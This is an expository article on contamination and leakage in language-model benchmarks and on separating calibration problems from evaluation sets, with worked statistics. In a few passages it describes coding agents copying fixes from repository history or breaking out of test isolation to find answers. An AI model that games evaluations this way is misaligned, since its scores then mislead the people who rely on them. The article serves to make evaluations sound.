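# Contamination and leakage in language-model benchmarks: keeping calibration problems apart from the evaluation set

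## What contamination is and how it enters a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Benchmark contamination is any influence of those problems on the system, or on the people who test it, that makes the score a poor guide to how the system will do on new problems of the same kind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are especially prone to contamination because they learn from large collections of text that often include the benchmarks themselves. A few percentage points on a popular benchmark could also be worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*.

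### Benchmarks, harnesses and scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems briefly, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the stored one.

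The prompt is the text the model receives. It contains the problem, some instructions and often a few solved examples. The harness, or scaffold, is the code around the model that sends the prompt, provides tools such as a web browser, limits the budget and collects the answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the whole test, from the agent harness, which lets a model work through many steps with tools. Both affect the result, so "harness" can refer to both. A grader marks each answer, and the score is usually the share of problems marked correct. Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, tools and harness to get the best performance from a model.

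Few people care how a model does on the particular problems in a benchmark. As Bean and colleagues point out, those problems are in effect a sample from a much larger set that the researchers could have used. A score on the sample indicates how the model would do on the larger set only if nothing in the model's training or the testers' choices favored the sampled problems over the others.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of some kind, so it should score about 60 on 100 new ones. If 20 of the 100 were instead in its training data, with answers, and it recalls them all, it gets those 20 right and about 48 of the other 80, for a score of about 68. The 20 problems are exposed items, meaning evaluation problems that appeared in its training data, in any wording. The extra 8 points, which don't help predict how the model will do on new problems, are score inflation, the part of a score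 that comes from contamination or leakage rather than from the capability claimed.

You can't tell this from the score of 68 alone. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key.

### Three routes into a score

Training contamination is the presence of evaluation problems, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, a few solved examples and the first abstract-algebra question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The model answered the question and then wrote out the next three test questions in order, with their options and correct answers, although none of them was in its input. On HumanEval,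 a set of programming problems, it reproduced 96% of the problems together with their reference solutions, including a typing error from one of the originals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% under the same procedure. A model probably could not write out a long problem and its solution word for word without having trained on them.

Benchmark problems get into training data in several ways. Developers collect text from the web, where public benchmarks are posted. Benchmark builders also reuse old material. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed took data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Evaluators can also expose problems by typing them into a company's web interface, which gives that company a copy. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets this way.

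Design contamination happens when evaluation problems influence the choices of the people who build the prompt, harness, grader or benchmark. Suppose an evaluator runs a draft prompt on 100 problems and gets a score of 58. She reads the failures, notices that the model often writes a decimal where the answer key has a fraction, and adds an instruction about fractions. She tries three other wordings, keeps the best and reports 65. The training data contained none of these problems and the model looked nothing up during the test, but the problems still affected the score through her choices. Part of the gain may be real, since the instruction about fractions could help on new problems too. Another part may come from fitting the prompt to quirks of these 100 problems. To find out how much, she would need to test the prompt on problems that played no part in her choices.

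Evaluators do have to make such choices. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies, warns that testers can misjudge a model by eliciting too little, which leaves abilities hidden, or by letting the elicitation overfit. It says evaluators who refine a prompt or a marking scheme should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record shows readers that tuning took place but does not remove its effect from the score.

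Design contamination can also lower a score. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, filtered most candidate problems by admitting one to the hardest subset only if a panel of large open models had failed to solve it. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B were on that panel and later scored 11% and 8% on the subset. Those scores probably understate the two models' ability relative to models that had no part in the selection.

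Run-time leakage happens when the model obtains the answers during the test, such as from the web or from files in the test environment. For example, a coding agent may be asked to fix a bug in a copy of a software project that still contains the project's version history, including the later change that fixed the bug. The agent can then find the fix in the history, copy it and pass. Its score would be the same if it had worked out the fix itself, but the transcript, the full record of the attempt, would show the copying.

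Most of the literature uses "contamination" only for leakage through training. Ravaut and colleagues define it as any leakage of evaluation data into training data, and distinguish leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question and answer together. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) defines it as unintended overlap between training and test sets, but notes that the field has no agreed definition. A contamination check in this sense does not cover how the testers chose the prompt or what the model could access during the run.

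### Five types and the remedy for each

Angulo and colleagues identify five types of contamination by asking which threats to a score remain after an evaluator applies a given protection.

| Type | What reaches the system | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The problem itself, in any form | Holding the problems out; decontamination |
| Derivative | The source document behind the problem | Control over where the source material comes from; problems that require combining several sources |
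| Temporal | The outcome that settled the question | Problems about matters still unsettled at the end of the training data |
| Distributional | The pattern that the problem follows | Altered versions that test the same skill; new problems from a published generator |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | Cleaning and isolating the test environment; reviewing transcripts |

The five types differ in when the information arrives and what it is about. In one type, the information arrives during the run. In the other four, it arrives in training and is about the problem itself, the material someone wrote the problem from, the event that later settled it, or only the general population of such problems. The table orders the types so that the typical remedy for each one does not remove the type below it.

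Besides secrecy, the usual remedy for direct contamination is decontamination, which means removing evaluation problems and their variants from training data, or removing exposed items from an evaluation set. Benchmark builders can help by putting a canary string, a unique random text, in the benchmark files so that developers can filter the files out or recognise them later. Decontamination is difficult because problems can appear in altered forms. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes problems from the MATH-500 benchmark that turned up in training data in Chinese translation. Some had also been changed to ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. Such a text shares almost no word sequences with the benchmark, but a model can still learn the answer from it. By the test Angulo and colleagues use,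 this contamination is direct, because holding the benchmark out would have prevented the exposure.

Their example of the derivative type is a private clinical genomics benchmark whose builders wrote the problems from published case reports. The benchmark never leaked, but the reports are on the web, and a model trained on them can recall which gene goes with which disease. The temporal type does not depend on any particular document. If a problem asks for a prediction from the evidence available in a past year, and the model's training data extends beyond the discovery, the model can recall the outcome. A search for matching text can miss this because the problem may be newly written. The remedy also depends on the model's training cutoff, which developers report themselves and outsiders cannot verify.

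The distributional type is the hardest to define. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a model that has seen three questions in the style of GSM8K may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may complete the next one by following a learned pattern. The guide calls this task contamination, but Angulo and colleagues list that term under the temporal type. To test for distributional contamination, an evaluator decides before scoring which changes to make to the problems, choosing ones that should not affect the skill required, such as new names and numbers. The evaluator then reports the scores on the original and altered problems side by side.

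A gap between a model's scores on the original and altered tasks is evidence, but not proof, that the model is familiar with the pattern of the originals. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares 89 coding tasks with versions that have different requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% on the originals and 68.0% on the altered versions. The paper takes this as a sign of "benchmaxxing", its word for optimising towards a benchmark without training on the test examples. Some of the drop could equally come from the altered tasks being harder. A fresh counterpart, a new set built to match an older benchmark in content and difficulty, has the same weakness if the match is poor.

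Acquired contamination corresponds to run-time leakage. The model may find the answer in the test environment or on the open web, or it may break out of its isolation to reach it. Nothing reliably prevents such a breakout, and outside monitoring can at best detect it. The other four types concern the relation between a benchmark and a body of training data, but acquired contamination occurs in a single run of one model in one harness, so a benchmark's builders cannot rule it out for everyone who later uses the benchmark.

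The paper's central claim is that a private evaluation set prevents only the direct type of contamination. The builders of the genomics benchmark can keep its problems private, but the case reports remain public, later discoveries still enter the training data, and the format may resemble thousands of exercises the model has trained on. An agent may also find an answer file that someone left in the test environment. The claim is slightly too strong, because keeping the answer key off the web also stops a model from finding it there, though the model may still find the case reports. The paper also reports an audit of 38 public documents, none of which addressed all five types.

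Whether an exposure counts as contamination depends on what the score is supposed to support, as Angulo and colleagues accept. If a model has read published case reports, that is no problem for a hospital that wants it to know them well, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who claims that the model infers genes from evidence. Similarly, practice on 10,000 word problems undermines a claim about general reasoning far more than a claim about word problems.

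Design contamination fits none of the taxonomy's five types. The taxonomy tracks how information about answers reaches the system, but in the fractions example the information reached the evaluator, who used it to improve the prompt. The improved prompt need not contain the answer to any problem. None of the remedies in the table would have prevented her from tuning the prompt on the scored problems. She could have written the problems that morning, kept them secret and cut the network connection, and still have done so. The disclosure form that accompanies the taxonomy comes closest to addressing this with its elicitation entry, which covers the harness and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them. An evaluator could fill in that entry truthfully without revealing that she had developed the prompt on the scored problems.

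### The senses of "calibration"

Evaluators protect against design contamination by dividing the problems into two sets. They use the calibration set, also called a development or dev set, for exploratory prompting and for choosing the prompt, the harness, the rules for extracting answers and any thresholds. The evaluation set, also called a held-out or test set, produces the reported score and must not inform any choice made before then. Angulo and colleagues use "held-out" for problems kept out of the model's training data. Here the problems must also be kept out of the evaluator's decisions, and a set can easily meet one condition but not the other.

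In the same literature, "calibration" sometimes also refers to items that anchor a scale of difficulty. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark that consists mostly of unsolved problems. Its "Level 0" problems already have known solutions and are included "for calibration", to help readers interpret results on the harder levels. Son and colleagues, comparing models with human teams, likewise drew 49 "Calibration" and 30 "Challenge" problems. The first group appears to come from the easier collection that they elsewhere call SOOHAK-Mini. All 79 problems counted towards the reported scores, so the "Calibration" problems were not a calibration set in the sense of problems used to set up a test.

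In statistics and machine learning, calibration usually means the match between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Evaluators also use "calibrating a grader" to mean checking its marks against those of human experts.

A single study can involve more than one of these senses. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tests detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The researchers chose their prompts in a separate development phase. They then used "calibration" splits of 2,000 and 1,000 examples to adjust the detectors' confidence and to fit the thresholds for allowing, deferring or blocking a text, and checked the whole protocol on another 1,000. They froze every model, prompt and threshold before running the final test on 47,611 examples. By the definitions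 above, the calibration set includes all the examples behind their earlier choices, even those used for prompt development, which the study does not call calibration.

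## Dividing the problems before any prompting begins

An evaluator needs to divide the problems before trying a prompt on any of them. Once she has read the model's answers to a problem, what she learned may affect every later choice, so she can use that problem only for calibration. To divide the problems, she removes duplicates, groups related problems, randomly assigns whole groups to the calibration set or the evaluation set, seals the evaluation set, and writes down what she will freeze before opening it.

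### Duplicates and families

Exact copies of a problem can land in both sets. If they land in the same set, the problem counts twice in the score. The evaluator therefore compares the problems, ignoring spacing, capitals and punctuation, and keeps one copy of each.

Grouping is for problems that differ but share an origin. Benchmark builders often produce several problems from one source, such as variants of a template with different names and numbers, questions about one passage, or bugs from one software repository. If a new prompt corrects the model's mistake on one variant, it will probably correct the same mistake on the others. An evaluation problem is therefore not really new if another problem from the same source was used to choose the prompt.

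Drawing problems individually at random splits most families between the calibration and evaluation sets. Suppose 500 problems come from 100 templates with five variants each, and the evaluator draws 100 problems for calibration, so that each problem has a one-in-five chance of being drawn. About 59% of the evaluation problems (1 − 0.8⁴) will then have at least one of their four siblings in the calibration set. With ten variants per template and the same chance of being drawn, the figure would be about 87%.

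Families can also have more than one level. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used a pilot set from GSM-Symbolic to predict how precise a later evaluation would be. GSM-Symbolic turns 100 questions from GSM8K into 250 templates at three levels of difficulty. Qiu first divided the templates separately within each level, so no template was in both the pilot set and the held-out set. But each original question has a template at two or three levels. The pilot templates came from roughly 35 original questions, and in 20 random divisions, between 28 and 37 of these questions also had a template in the held-out set at another level.

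Qiu then repeated the analysis, dividing the problems by original question. Results for single attempts barely changed, but results for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, got worse. In the design with the fewest templates, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 80% of the time under the first division and 76% under the division by question. Part of that drop may be due to the small size of the new pilot set, which contained only 15 distinct questions. Still, an evaluator should group problems by the earliest source they have in common, which here is the original question rather than the template.

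Which problems to keep together depends on the material. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, groups all problems from the same textbook chapter because they share notation and intermediate results. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) groups all questions about the same image.

### Drawing the sets within strata

The evaluator next sorts the groups into strata by topic and difficulty. Within each stratum, she shuffles the groups with a recorded random seed and moves whole groups into the calibration set until it holds the planned share. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistaken beliefs, assigned 18 families of problems to development and 42 to the test in each subject domain, giving 972 development and 2,268 test problems, with no family in both sets.

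Difficulty ratings should come from people or from the results of earlier systems, because getting them from the model under test would mean running it on the evaluation problems. Qiu, for example, graded coding tasks by how many other systems had solved them.

A random draw without enough strata can easily miss a rare kind of problem. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) compared the marks that language models and human examiners gave to 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They drew a random sample of 153 assignments for calibration, stratified by university, and kept the other 608 for the test. They used the calibration set to compare 27 prompts for each of three models, work out how common each grade was, weight the models when combining their marks, and fit corrections for bias.

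All five Cambridge assignments with a Third, the lowest passing class, fell in the test set. With 27 of the 133 Cambridge assignments going to calibration, the chance of this was almost one in three. The chosen prompts gave the models the frequency of each grade in the calibration set, so the Cambridge figures included no Thirds. The models overmarked the weakest work at all three universities, so calibration examples would have been most useful at this end of the scale. Stratifying by grade as well as by university would have put one of the five in the calibration set.

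Corsi and colleagues also sampled individual essays rather than whole assignments. The 761 essays answered only 87 assignments, so essays on the same question probably ended up in both the calibration and evaluation sets. This suits a university that wants to mark more essays on the same questions, but a claim about new questions would require all essays on each assignment to be in the same set.

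Keeping groups whole is harder when there are few of them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, draws on only 12 repositories, and only three of them supply 40 tasks or more. An evaluator who keeps repositories whole cannot make both sets resemble the full benchmark. She should still keep them whole if she wants to know how an agent will perform in unfamiliar repositories. If she wants to know how it will perform on further tasks in the same 12, she can divide the tasks within each repository and report that she did. Splitting a repository is less risky than splitting a template. Qiu found that the repository typically explained about 3% of the variation in whether a system solved a task, whereas the template explained about three quarters of the variation in success on GSM-Symbolic. However, a prompt with notes on a repository's quirks would still carry over to the evaluation tasks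 from that repository.

### Checking for near-duplicates across the two sets

Labels for source and template can be wrong or missing, so the evaluator should also compare the text of the two sets. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *PreMoE*, a paper on shrinking large language models by keeping only the components that appear useful on a calibration set. They compared 2,200 calibration prompts with every evaluation prompt and flagged pairs whose overlap in 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words) was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also flagged pairs whose embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) had a similarity above 0.9.

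Neither check flagged a pair. Three pairs had embedding similarities between 0.85 and 0.9, but they were generic templates with different content. Pei and colleagues removed them as a precaution, and the average score of the shrunken DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 76.52 to 76.47. Similarity scores don't measure how much doubtful pairs affect the results, so it is good practice to repeat the analysis without them.

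Such checks find exact copies more reliably than variants of the same problem. Two variants of a word problem may differ in a name or number every few words and so share no run of 13 words. *FocusMem* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, addresses this by excluding any stored example that matches an evaluation task in its identifier, its annotated instance, or its instruction template with the variable parts blanked out. Images need their own checks. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* compared exact image data and perceptual hashes, codes that stay the same when an image changes only slightly, and found no overlap between its sets.

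A colleague who will not write the prompts should also read the most similar pairs, whatever their scores, because the reader will see evaluation problems.

### Sealing the evaluation set

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single character produces a different code. The evaluator lists each problem's identifier, group and assigned set in a manifest, along with the random seed. She hashes the manifest and the evaluation file, then sends both codes to someone outside the team. Anyone can later use the codes to confirm that she scored the same problems she had set aside.

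A matching hash does not show that nobody read the file. To establish that, the evaluator needs restricted access and a log of who opened the file, when and why. Some benchmarks have neither. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, would publish all 600 of its items and ask teams not to look at 180 of them while building their systems. An evaluator using such a benchmark can log her own team's access, but she has to trust other teams' accounts of whether they looked at those items.

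Before anyone opens the evaluation set, the evaluator writes down what she will no longer change:

- the model version, its settings and the number of attempts at each problem;
- the prompt, including any solved examples;
- the harness, its tools and its budget;
- the rules for extracting and marking answers, with any thresholds;
- the main measure, and the result that would count as success;
- the treatment of crashed runs and faulty problems.

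The solved examples need particular care, because evaluators often take them from the same collection as the test problems. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) removed every test question from the pool of possible examples.

The separation between development and test questions is unusually strict in Pagadala's study, which compares two signals for stopping a language model early to save computation. The model passes its input through the same layers up to four times, and the signals are its built-in gate and a small added classifier, called a probe. Pagadala used 20,250 development questions to make every choice and kept 8,517 others for a single final test. A salted hash, a code computed from each question combined with a fixed extra text, kept the two sets apart.

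The test program first checked the hashes of the written protocol, the frozen settings, the model file and the manifest. It then created a marker file recording that the test set had been opened, before reading the test data. The program would not start if the marker already existed, which prevented a second run when Pagadala later launched it again by mistake. The paper discloses that the mistaken launch overwrote the console transcript of the real run.

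The frozen protocol mattered because the result depended on the rule for choosing each signal's threshold. Pagadala tested two rules, both of which limited the loss of accuracy on the development questions to one percentage point. The stricter rule also required the upper end of the estimated range for that loss to stay below one point. The probe saved 5.3 percentage points more computation than the gate under the stricter rule, but 2.2 points less under the looser one. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing these numbers could have declared either signal the winner. Pagadala had named the stricter rule as the main test in advance and had fixed the conditions for a pass, a fail and an inconclusive result.

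*From Detection to Decision*, the prompt-injection study, goes further by using separate data for different choices. The researchers used one set of examples to choose among three prompts for a language-model judge, another to fit the thresholds of the first-stage detectors, and a third to fit the judge's own threshold. Separate data helps because the winning prompt usually owes part of its lead to luck on the examples used to select it, and a threshold fitted on the same examples would reflect that luck.

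Freezing still allows later analysis. The same researchers used the final data to calculate that a detector would have to pass more than 91.8% of inputs to the judge for the system to miss at most 1% of attacks. They presented this as a description of the results and not as a setting to use, since they had derived it from the test labels.

### How many problems to set aside

Each problem put in the calibration set leaves one fewer for scoring, which makes the score less precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for calculating that precision. If a model answers a share p of n independent problems correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a score of 60% on 500 problems, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the interval is about ±4.3 points.

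| Calibration problems | Evaluation problems | 95% interval, evaluation score | 95% interval, calibration score | Smallest reliably detectable difference between two prompts on the calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | ±4.3 | – | – |
| 50 | 450 | ±4.5 | ±13.6 | 16 |
| 100 | 400 | ±4.8 | ±9.6 | 12 |
| 200 | 300 | ±5.5 | ±6.8 | 9 |
| 250 | 250 | ±6.1 | ±6.1 | 8 |

Setting aside 100 problems for calibration widens the interval on the reported score by only half a point. The calibration set is the weak part of this split, because the score on it is uncertain by almost ten points either way.

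Comparing two prompts on the same problems is more precise than these intervals suggest, because the mix of easy and hard problems is the same for both. Only the problems solved with one prompt but not the other affect the comparison. If these make up a share d of the n problems and the prompts' scores differ by δ, the standard error of the difference is √((d − δ²)/n). A real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. The last column of the table assumes that d is 20%. On 100 problems, the smallest difference the evaluator can reliably detect is then 12 points, as when the new prompt gains 16 problems and loses 4. If she had tested the two prompts on separate sets of 100, it would be about 19 points.

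The evaluator in the earlier example, who raised her score from 58 to 65 by adding an instruction about fractions, had much weaker evidence than that. If the new prompt gained 14 problems and lost 7, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −2 to +16 points. If the two prompts disagreed at the same rate, detecting a true difference of 5 points would take about 650 problems, more than the whole benchmark contains. The software library *evalci* (2026) does such calculations and can use simulation when the same problems tend to be hard for both systems.

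Running each problem several times helps when much of the noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

All these figures assume independent problems. If each source supplies V problems, the interval widens by a factor of about √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how closely results from the same source agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic. With that ρ, if the 400 evaluation problems were ten variants each of 40 templates, the interval would be about ±13 points instead of ±4.8. When Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points if the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points if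 they came from ten. When problems share sources, the evaluator should therefore count the sources in each set as well as the problems.

Recent designs divide their problems in different proportions. Corsi and colleagues used a fifth for calibration, which gave them only 27 assignments from Cambridge and 34 from Nottingham. The best prompt for each university was unstable with so few assignments, so they chose one prompt design per model for all three universities. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* reserves 70% of its items for development. It keeps 30% blind, rather than the more usual 20%, so that each linguistic phenomenon has about nine blind items, which is still only enough for a rough impression. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has 500 test items, 498 validation items and a reserve of 672 to replace the test items if they leak. No validation item shares a question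 with a test item.

### Benchmarks with ten or twenty problems

A set of ten or twenty problems is too small to set any aside for calibration. Even ten calibration problems would hardly help the evaluator choose a prompt. A new prompt would have to solve at least six problems that the old one failed, and fail none that the old one solved, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test.

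The usual interval formula also breaks down. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that on a benchmark of 20 questions it gives intervals that extend beyond 100% or shrink to nothing. A model that gets every question right has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its ability were certain. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

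(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

The Wilson interval runs from 39% to 78% for 12 correct answers out of 20, from 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10, and from 72% to 100% for 10 out of 10.

All the problems then have to go into the evaluation set, and the calibration problems must come from elsewhere. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research mathematics, shows how this can work. Its first round, described in *First Proof* (2026), released ten questions for anyone to try and kept the answers encrypted. The organisers considered ten questions too few for a benchmark and treated the round as an experiment. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. Each system had one attempt of up to 24 hours with no human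 help. The organisers set aside a separate, smaller group of problems for the public to experiment with.

One entrant was ProofCouncil, an agent in which one model writes proofs and another criticises them. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (*ProofCouncil*, 2026) developed it on 33 other problems, 30 from working mathematicians and three from the public list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. They ran three trials on single problems, then three runs of ten problems each. Between runs they changed prompts and fixed bugs, and for the last run they raised the limit on rounds of revision from 10 to 200. The mathematicians who had supplied the problems commented on the attempted proofs, so the developers got expert marking similar to First Proof's. Calibration problems from elsewhere are most useful when they match the evaluation problems in difficulty and in how people will judge the answers.

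ProofCouncil solved six of the ten First Proof problems, counting proofs that needed only minor revisions. It submitted nothing on one problem because the service that supplied its models repeatedly timed out, and Schmitt and colleagues left that problem out of their further analysis. On a set this small, leaving out one technical failure raises the score from 60% to 67%. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the same nine problems. A lead of two could easily be luck, even if ProofCouncil solved everything the single query did.

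Ten problems are enough to reveal very large differences between systems. In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, ProofCouncil passed nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven and the weakest of the five systems none, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Chance could easily explain the gap between nine and seven, but probably not the gap between nine and none. By then the organisers had published the second round's problems, human solutions and referee reports, so a team preparing for the third round could calibrate on ten closely matched problems without using the new ones.

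## Developing prompts on the calibration set

With the evaluation set sealed, the evaluator can use the calibration problems however she likes. She can read the answers, run the model hundreds of times and rewrite the prompt after each run. She wants a prompt and a harness that get the best from the model on this kind of problem, including on problems she didn't use to develop them.

### What an evaluator can tune

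It is hard to guess which changes to a prompt's wording will help. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that compare AI-written clinical notes with the transcript of the consultation and flag errors. The prompt for one of these judges said that omissions did not count as errors. With that line, the judge flagged 16.4% of notes with omissions. Deleting the line lowered the share to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The judge wrongly flagged about 12% of intact notes under all three wordings. Someone who had tried only the deletion might have concluded that the wording made no difference.

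The evaluator can also choose which calibration problems to put in the prompt as solved examples, how many, and in what order. She should exclude those problems when she scores that prompt, because the model can copy their answers.

There are many more choices to make about tools and the rest of the harness. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists giving the model a command line or internet access, generating several answers and picking the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other.

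The token budget limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model may produce. Han and Kim (2026) found in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* that this limit can interact badly with the rules for extracting answers. They ran three automatic prompt optimisers, which use a language model to rewrite a prompt and keep the versions that score well. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the new prompts raised the share of exactly correct answers by 21 to 34 points. They also appeared to make the model's citations much worse, increasing violations by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points.

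Most of that damage came from the token limit. Han and Kim had capped every response at 200 tokens, but the new prompts led the model to reason before giving its answer in the required format, so between 13.9% and 47.0% of responses ended before any answer appeared. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, these failures disappeared, the remaining loss was below one point, and accuracy rose further.

A tight reasoning budget can also make a good prompt look weak. Fox and colleagues' optimiser produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the judge had no reasoning budget to do this during the search. On held-out notes, the judge using this prompt scored a note with an omission below the intact version 54.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a reasoning budget, the same prompt reached 66.9%. It is therefore best to compare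 prompts under a generous budget first, then again under a smaller one if cost requires it.

Changing the grader's prompt can raise the score without improving the answers. Evaluators should judge a grader by how well it agrees with human markers, and re-mark earlier runs whenever they change it. *Best Practice*, the NAAIMES guidance, also recommends that evaluators use the same grader and marking scheme for every model they compare. It allows more flexibility in the models' prompts. Evaluators comparing how well models follow a given prompt should give them all the same one, but those measuring what each model can do may need a different prompt for each.

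### From the first run to a frozen prompt

The evaluator starts with a plain prompt and a handful of problems to check that the harness works. NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean that the company hosting the model is running a compressed version, or that the harness formats the conversation incorrectly. The evaluator then runs the whole calibration set with the plain prompt to get a baseline for judging later changes.

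Suppose the evaluator who added an instruction about fractions had put her 100 problems in a calibration set from the start. Her first prompt scores 58. Next she reads the transcripts and sorts the 42 failures by cause. In nine, the model found the right value but wrote it as a decimal. In five, it ran out of tokens. The other 28 contain mathematical mistakes.

She could tell the model to write fractions, but making the answer parser accept any equal value would be better, since that works whatever form the model uses. She can also raise the token limit. Together, these two repairs can add at most 14 points. For the mathematical mistakes, she might give the model a Python interpreter or ask it to check its work.

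She makes one change at a time, reruns the same problems, and lists the ones the model newly solves or newly fails. If she made three changes at once, gains from one could mask the harm from another. She logs every change, including the ones she rejects. She should be suspicious of any instruction that makes sense only for one or two problems in the set.

To test whether a fix is general, she can write a few new problems similar to the one that prompted it. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) presents a tool that does something like this for people developing applications. The user marks a bad response and explains what is wrong with it. The tool generates similar cases for the user to label, then compares the model's responses before and after a prompt revision.

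Lee and Kahng argue that the test set and the prompt should be developed together, because developers can now revise a prompt in seconds and cannot foresee every case that users will bring. One of the five practitioners they interviewed spent two months adjusting prompts, then settled for the accuracy they had reached. In a study with 16 participants, people wrote more detailed instructions and built larger test sets with the tool being tested than with a simpler system.

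This is a sensible way to develop an application, since the growing set shows when an old fault returns. But the set is a calibration set in the sense used here, so the developer still needs a separate sample of inputs to estimate how well the application will do on new ones.

Software can run the whole cycle. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an optimiser that divides the calibration problems in two. It runs the current prompt on the first part and passes the failures to a language model, which proposes revised prompts. It then scores those prompts on the second part and keeps the best. The researchers ran only the optimiser's final prompt on a separate test set. A person working by hand can divide the calibration problems the same way, reading transcripts from one part and comparing prompts on the other.

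### Which failures an evaluator may repair

The most detailed published procedure for handling failures comes from METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could carry out dangerous tasks on their own. Its 2024 collection, *Resources*, includes guidelines for bringing out a model's abilities on a set of development tasks and then measuring them on a separate test set. The guidelines divide failures into three kinds.

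| Kind of failure | Examples | On the calibration set | On the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the instructions; the model refuses the task; the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a technical concept or loses track of earlier information | Make a good-faith effort to fix | Leave as a failure |
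| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the model uses one tool too often | Fix the most important ones, or decide to patch them | Leave as a failure, or repair if the evaluator made that decision during calibration |

A failure is spurious if it has little to do with the model's ability and a small fix would work on almost any set of tasks. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct it, and it should recur in the same direction. For example, a model might repeatedly assume that a human will do part of the work. A tradeoff also has an easy fix, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks. Telling an agent to check less often will help when it is running out of tokens and hurt when it is careless.

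This difference explains why METR allows some repairs after the test has begun. Restoring instructions that the harness cut off would help on any task, so the repair does not fit the harness to the evaluation problems. A browsing tool that garbles one particular web page is a harder case. METR counts this as a weakness of the agent rather than a bug, because adding special code for that page would tune the tool to one task.

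Work on the calibration set ends when the evaluator has dealt with every spurious failure and every other major kind of failure. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, she may stop after dealing with the five most important causes. An outside reviewer can then read the test transcripts and confirm that each remaining failure was real, was a tradeoff, or had not appeared during calibration.

Repairs at test time can change the result. Suppose an agent passes 55 of 100 evaluation tasks, and six of its failures are spurious. Counting all six as successes gives 61%. If the evaluator fixes the problem and reruns the six tasks, the agent may pass only four, which gives 59%. Rerunning is more accurate, because an agent that refused a task might have failed it even if it had tried. An evaluator who plans to make repairs should write down the rules before opening the evaluation set and report the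 score both before and after the repairs.

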